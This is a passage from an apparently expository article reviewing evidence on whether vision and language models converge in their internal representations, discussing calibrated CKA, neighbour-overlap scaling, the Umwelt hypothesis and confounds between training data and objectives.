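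Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects. They shuffle the pairing many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

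A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.33, and any raw score below 0.4 becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same number of Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

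Calibration can also make a gradual loss look abrupt. Suppose the raw score falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.2 as training data diverge, while the threshold stays at 0.4. The calibrated score falls from 0.33 to zero by the halfway point and stays there. The curve bends where the test can no longer detect agreement, so an experiment on diverging data should report the raw scores too.

*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the conclusion about overall geometry. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the most effective dimensions, even if the highest real score comes from other layers. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When the middle or last layer was chosen in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families tested.

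These trends are fragile, though. Two of the families had only three sizes each, and in another, BLOOMZ, normalising the vectors differently changed the middle-layer correlation from 0.70 to −1.00. It is therefore still unsettled whether larger models converge in their overall geometry, but there is stronger evidence that they converge in their neighbours.

### Why a larger comparison set lowers neighbour scores

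The neighbour evidence has its own weakness because it comes from small sets of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on increasingly large sets of images and captions. The two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, but 0.8% in a set of 15 million. When the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed about the same as the set grew.

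Neighbour scores can fall in this way even though the models haven't changed. Suppose both models place items on a flat map, and their maps differ by random errors, typically 1 millimetre in each direction. If there are 1,000 items and the ten nearest neighbours of "cat" lie within 1 centimetre of it, about nine of the ten will be the same in both models. With a million items on the same map, the ten nearest lie within about 0.3 millimetres. The typical error is about three times that distance, so only about one neighbour in twenty will match.

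Comparing a fixed number of neighbours therefore tests finer distinctions as the set grows. Among 1,000 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions, DINOv2 might find a car in the same pose while OpenLLaMA finds a caption about the same model of car, so the neighbours don't match even though both are reasonable choices.

The score need not fall if two models also agree on fine detail. *From Plato to Aristotle* measured the score on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs and captions, always using the ten nearest neighbours, and fitted it as a power of the number of items. The table gives the typical exponent for each kind of pair and, in the last column, how much of the score would remain with 64 times as many items.

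| Pair of models | Exponent | Share of the score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 2% |

Models with the same training data kept nearly all their agreement at finer scales, while vision models lost most of their agreement with language models. Koepke and colleagues found a similar contrast with their larger sets, where two vision models or two language models still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours. The loss between vision and language models is therefore partly an effect of scale, but it also reflects real disagreement about detail.

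If the scores follow a power law, agreement falls by the same proportion each time the set doubles, with no abrupt drop at any particular level of detail. But the exponents come from only 29 pairs of models, and a straight-line fit could miss a bend.

This also affects comparisons between studies. Neighbour scores from 2,500 radiographs and from a million web images aren't comparable if both count ten neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that counting the same share of items gave nearly the same result with 10 and 100 neighbours, but not with a single neighbour.

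Koepke and colleagues also checked whether agreement rises as language models improve. With a million items, it did not rise when they counted ten neighbours, but it did when they counted the nearest 1%. They then tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. Recent models that did better in reasoning and general knowledge did not show the expected rise in agreement with DINOv2. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. So it's doubtful that scale alone will remove the differences between models trained on images and models trained on text.

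### Coarse and fine distinctions

Several studies have tested more directly which distinctions models share. Koepke and colleagues gave vision models ImageNet photographs and language models 500-word descriptions of the same photographs. They measured agreement by correlating the two models' lists of distances between items, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). The correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind agreed well even with all directions included, so the weaker directions weren't just noise.

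Other figures from the experiment are less clear. When the researchers averaged the vectors within each class, such as a breed of dog, RSA between vision and language models was 0.79, or about 84% of the score for the least similar pair of vision models. Within single classes, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models. By that comparison, vision and language models share fine distinctions almost as well as coarse ones.

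Language models also seem to agree more on coarse structure than on fine structure. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models on sentences from the web. The models' distances between sentences had a correlation of about 0.53 across all pairs, but only about 0.10 when the comparison was limited to each sentence's closest neighbours, 0.5% of the set.

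Some of this drop is expected, because a correlation falls when the values cover a narrower range, even if the errors stay the same size. If the distances between close neighbours had a sixth of the full spread, a correlation of 0.53 would fall to about 0.10 for this reason alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the models make larger errors about similar sentences. But errors of a given size obscure small differences before large ones, as they did on the map.

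Sentences with similar meanings didn't always produce low agreement. The correlation was 0.50 within groups of paraphrases, about the same as for a varied set of sentences, but 0.33 within groups that shared only their grammatical form. Sentences can be close in a model's space without being close in meaning, and vice versa.

Wu and Khosla also tested what the shared structure contains by giving one model the original sentences and the other altered ones. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely reduced agreement, whereas adding or removing a negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Even lists of made-up words gave a correlation of 0.31. So agreement between models can be quite strong even when their sentences differ in who did what to whom, and some of it has little to do with meaning.

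*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* provides the broadest evidence on vision, covering 162 models and 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers summarised the similarities between photographs in each model as 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or for red things. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models.

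Among the tenth of dimensions that reappeared most consistently, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object. Among the tenth that reappeared least, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object, which might differ in texture, viewpoint or colour. Human raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. On average, though, the less shared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the widely shared ones did.

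Together, these studies suggest that models differ more in fine distinctions than in coarse ones. They compare finished models, so they don't directly show the order in which agreement disappears as data diverge. But if models lose agreement on fine distinctions first, two medical models might stop agreeing on subtypes of a disease while both still separate diseases from drugs. A test of close neighbours would then detect the loss earlier than a test of categories.

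### The Umwelt hypothesis and clusters of models

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* offers another explanation for why models agree. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" to mean the part of the world that an animal can perceive and that matters to it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and neither kind of vision is a failed version of the other. A network likewise has an Umwelt, set by its data, architecture and training task.

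On this account, two models have similar representations to the extent that these conditions overlap. Some representations might still be common to every system, because almost any animal or robot needs to detect solid obstacles. But a network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to detect tumours can both perform well and still represent images differently. More data would not necessarily make their representations more similar.

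The hypothesis predicts that models trained under similar conditions will form clusters, and it also explains why so many public models agree. Most vision models learn from photographs people took of places where people live, and many learn categories people have named. Researchers who survey such models may be sampling a single cluster and mistaking it for the whole space.

Clusters could appear even if agreement declines gradually, so finding them would not show that it breaks down in a step. Suppose agreement is exactly 1 minus the divergence between two models' training sets. If every pair of web-trained models has a divergence of about 0.1, and each differs from a model trained on medical scans by about 0.8, the agreement scores will be near 0.9 and 0.2, with none in between because no pair of available models has an intermediate divergence.

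To find a step, researchers would need pairs of models at every level of divergence, including many between the clusters. A gap in agreement would suggest a step only if the divergence values had no matching gap. Measuring divergence requires details of the training data that many developers don't publish. Pooling different kinds of models could also hide separate steps, as averaging over many concepts can.

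### Why these comparisons can't isolate the effect of data

Public models that differ in their training data usually differ in other ways too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. In plots of how similar the models were, the clearest groups followed the training objective, the task used to train the model. Models trained to match images with text formed one group, and most models trained on images without labels formed another.

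But the models' training objectives were closely tied to their training data. Only the image-text models had trained on the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, had learned by classification. So a difference that seems to come from the objective could come from the data, or the reverse. Ciernik and colleagues also left out models with specialised training data, which would have been the most useful for studying divergence.

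The objective can matter even if the data are identical. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyses two contrastive learners that see data from the same distribution but minimise different losses. In the idealised model, if one learner places two items at squared distance D, the other places them at

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where t is a constant in the training process. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order of the distances stays the same, so the two learners agree on every neighbour, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they have. This isn't the main difference between real vision and language models, because allowing for such a distortion explained almost none of their disagreement.

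Other training choices have similar effects. In the same study, pairs of linear autoencoders were trained on separate samples from one distribution. Without any regularisation (a penalty or constraint that favours some solutions over others), none of the 48 pairs passed a strict test of agreement at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples. If two public models differ in a training choice like this, their disagreement could be mistaken for an effect of their data.

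Architecture can also raise agreement without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* used a different score and found almost no similarity between untrained models, so the result depends on the measure. A CKA of 0.6 between two trained transformers is therefore hard to interpret without the CKA between untrained ones.

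Matching models on everything except their training data helps isolate the data's effect, but it leaves few comparisons. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compares six models trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about a thousand classes, with six of similar architecture trained on ImageNet-21k. The two groups' dimensions reappeared in other models about equally often. But both collections contain similar kinds of photograph, so the test covers only a small part of the range of possible training data. The training task, by contrast, had a clear effect among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on simpler image-processing tasks.

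Two language models may agree because they trained on many of the same web pages or because different pages describe the same world, and matching can't separate these explanations. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the second, but *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that separating them at the scale of current models is an open problem. Doing so would require retraining large models without the shared pages but with enough other text to cover the same subjects.
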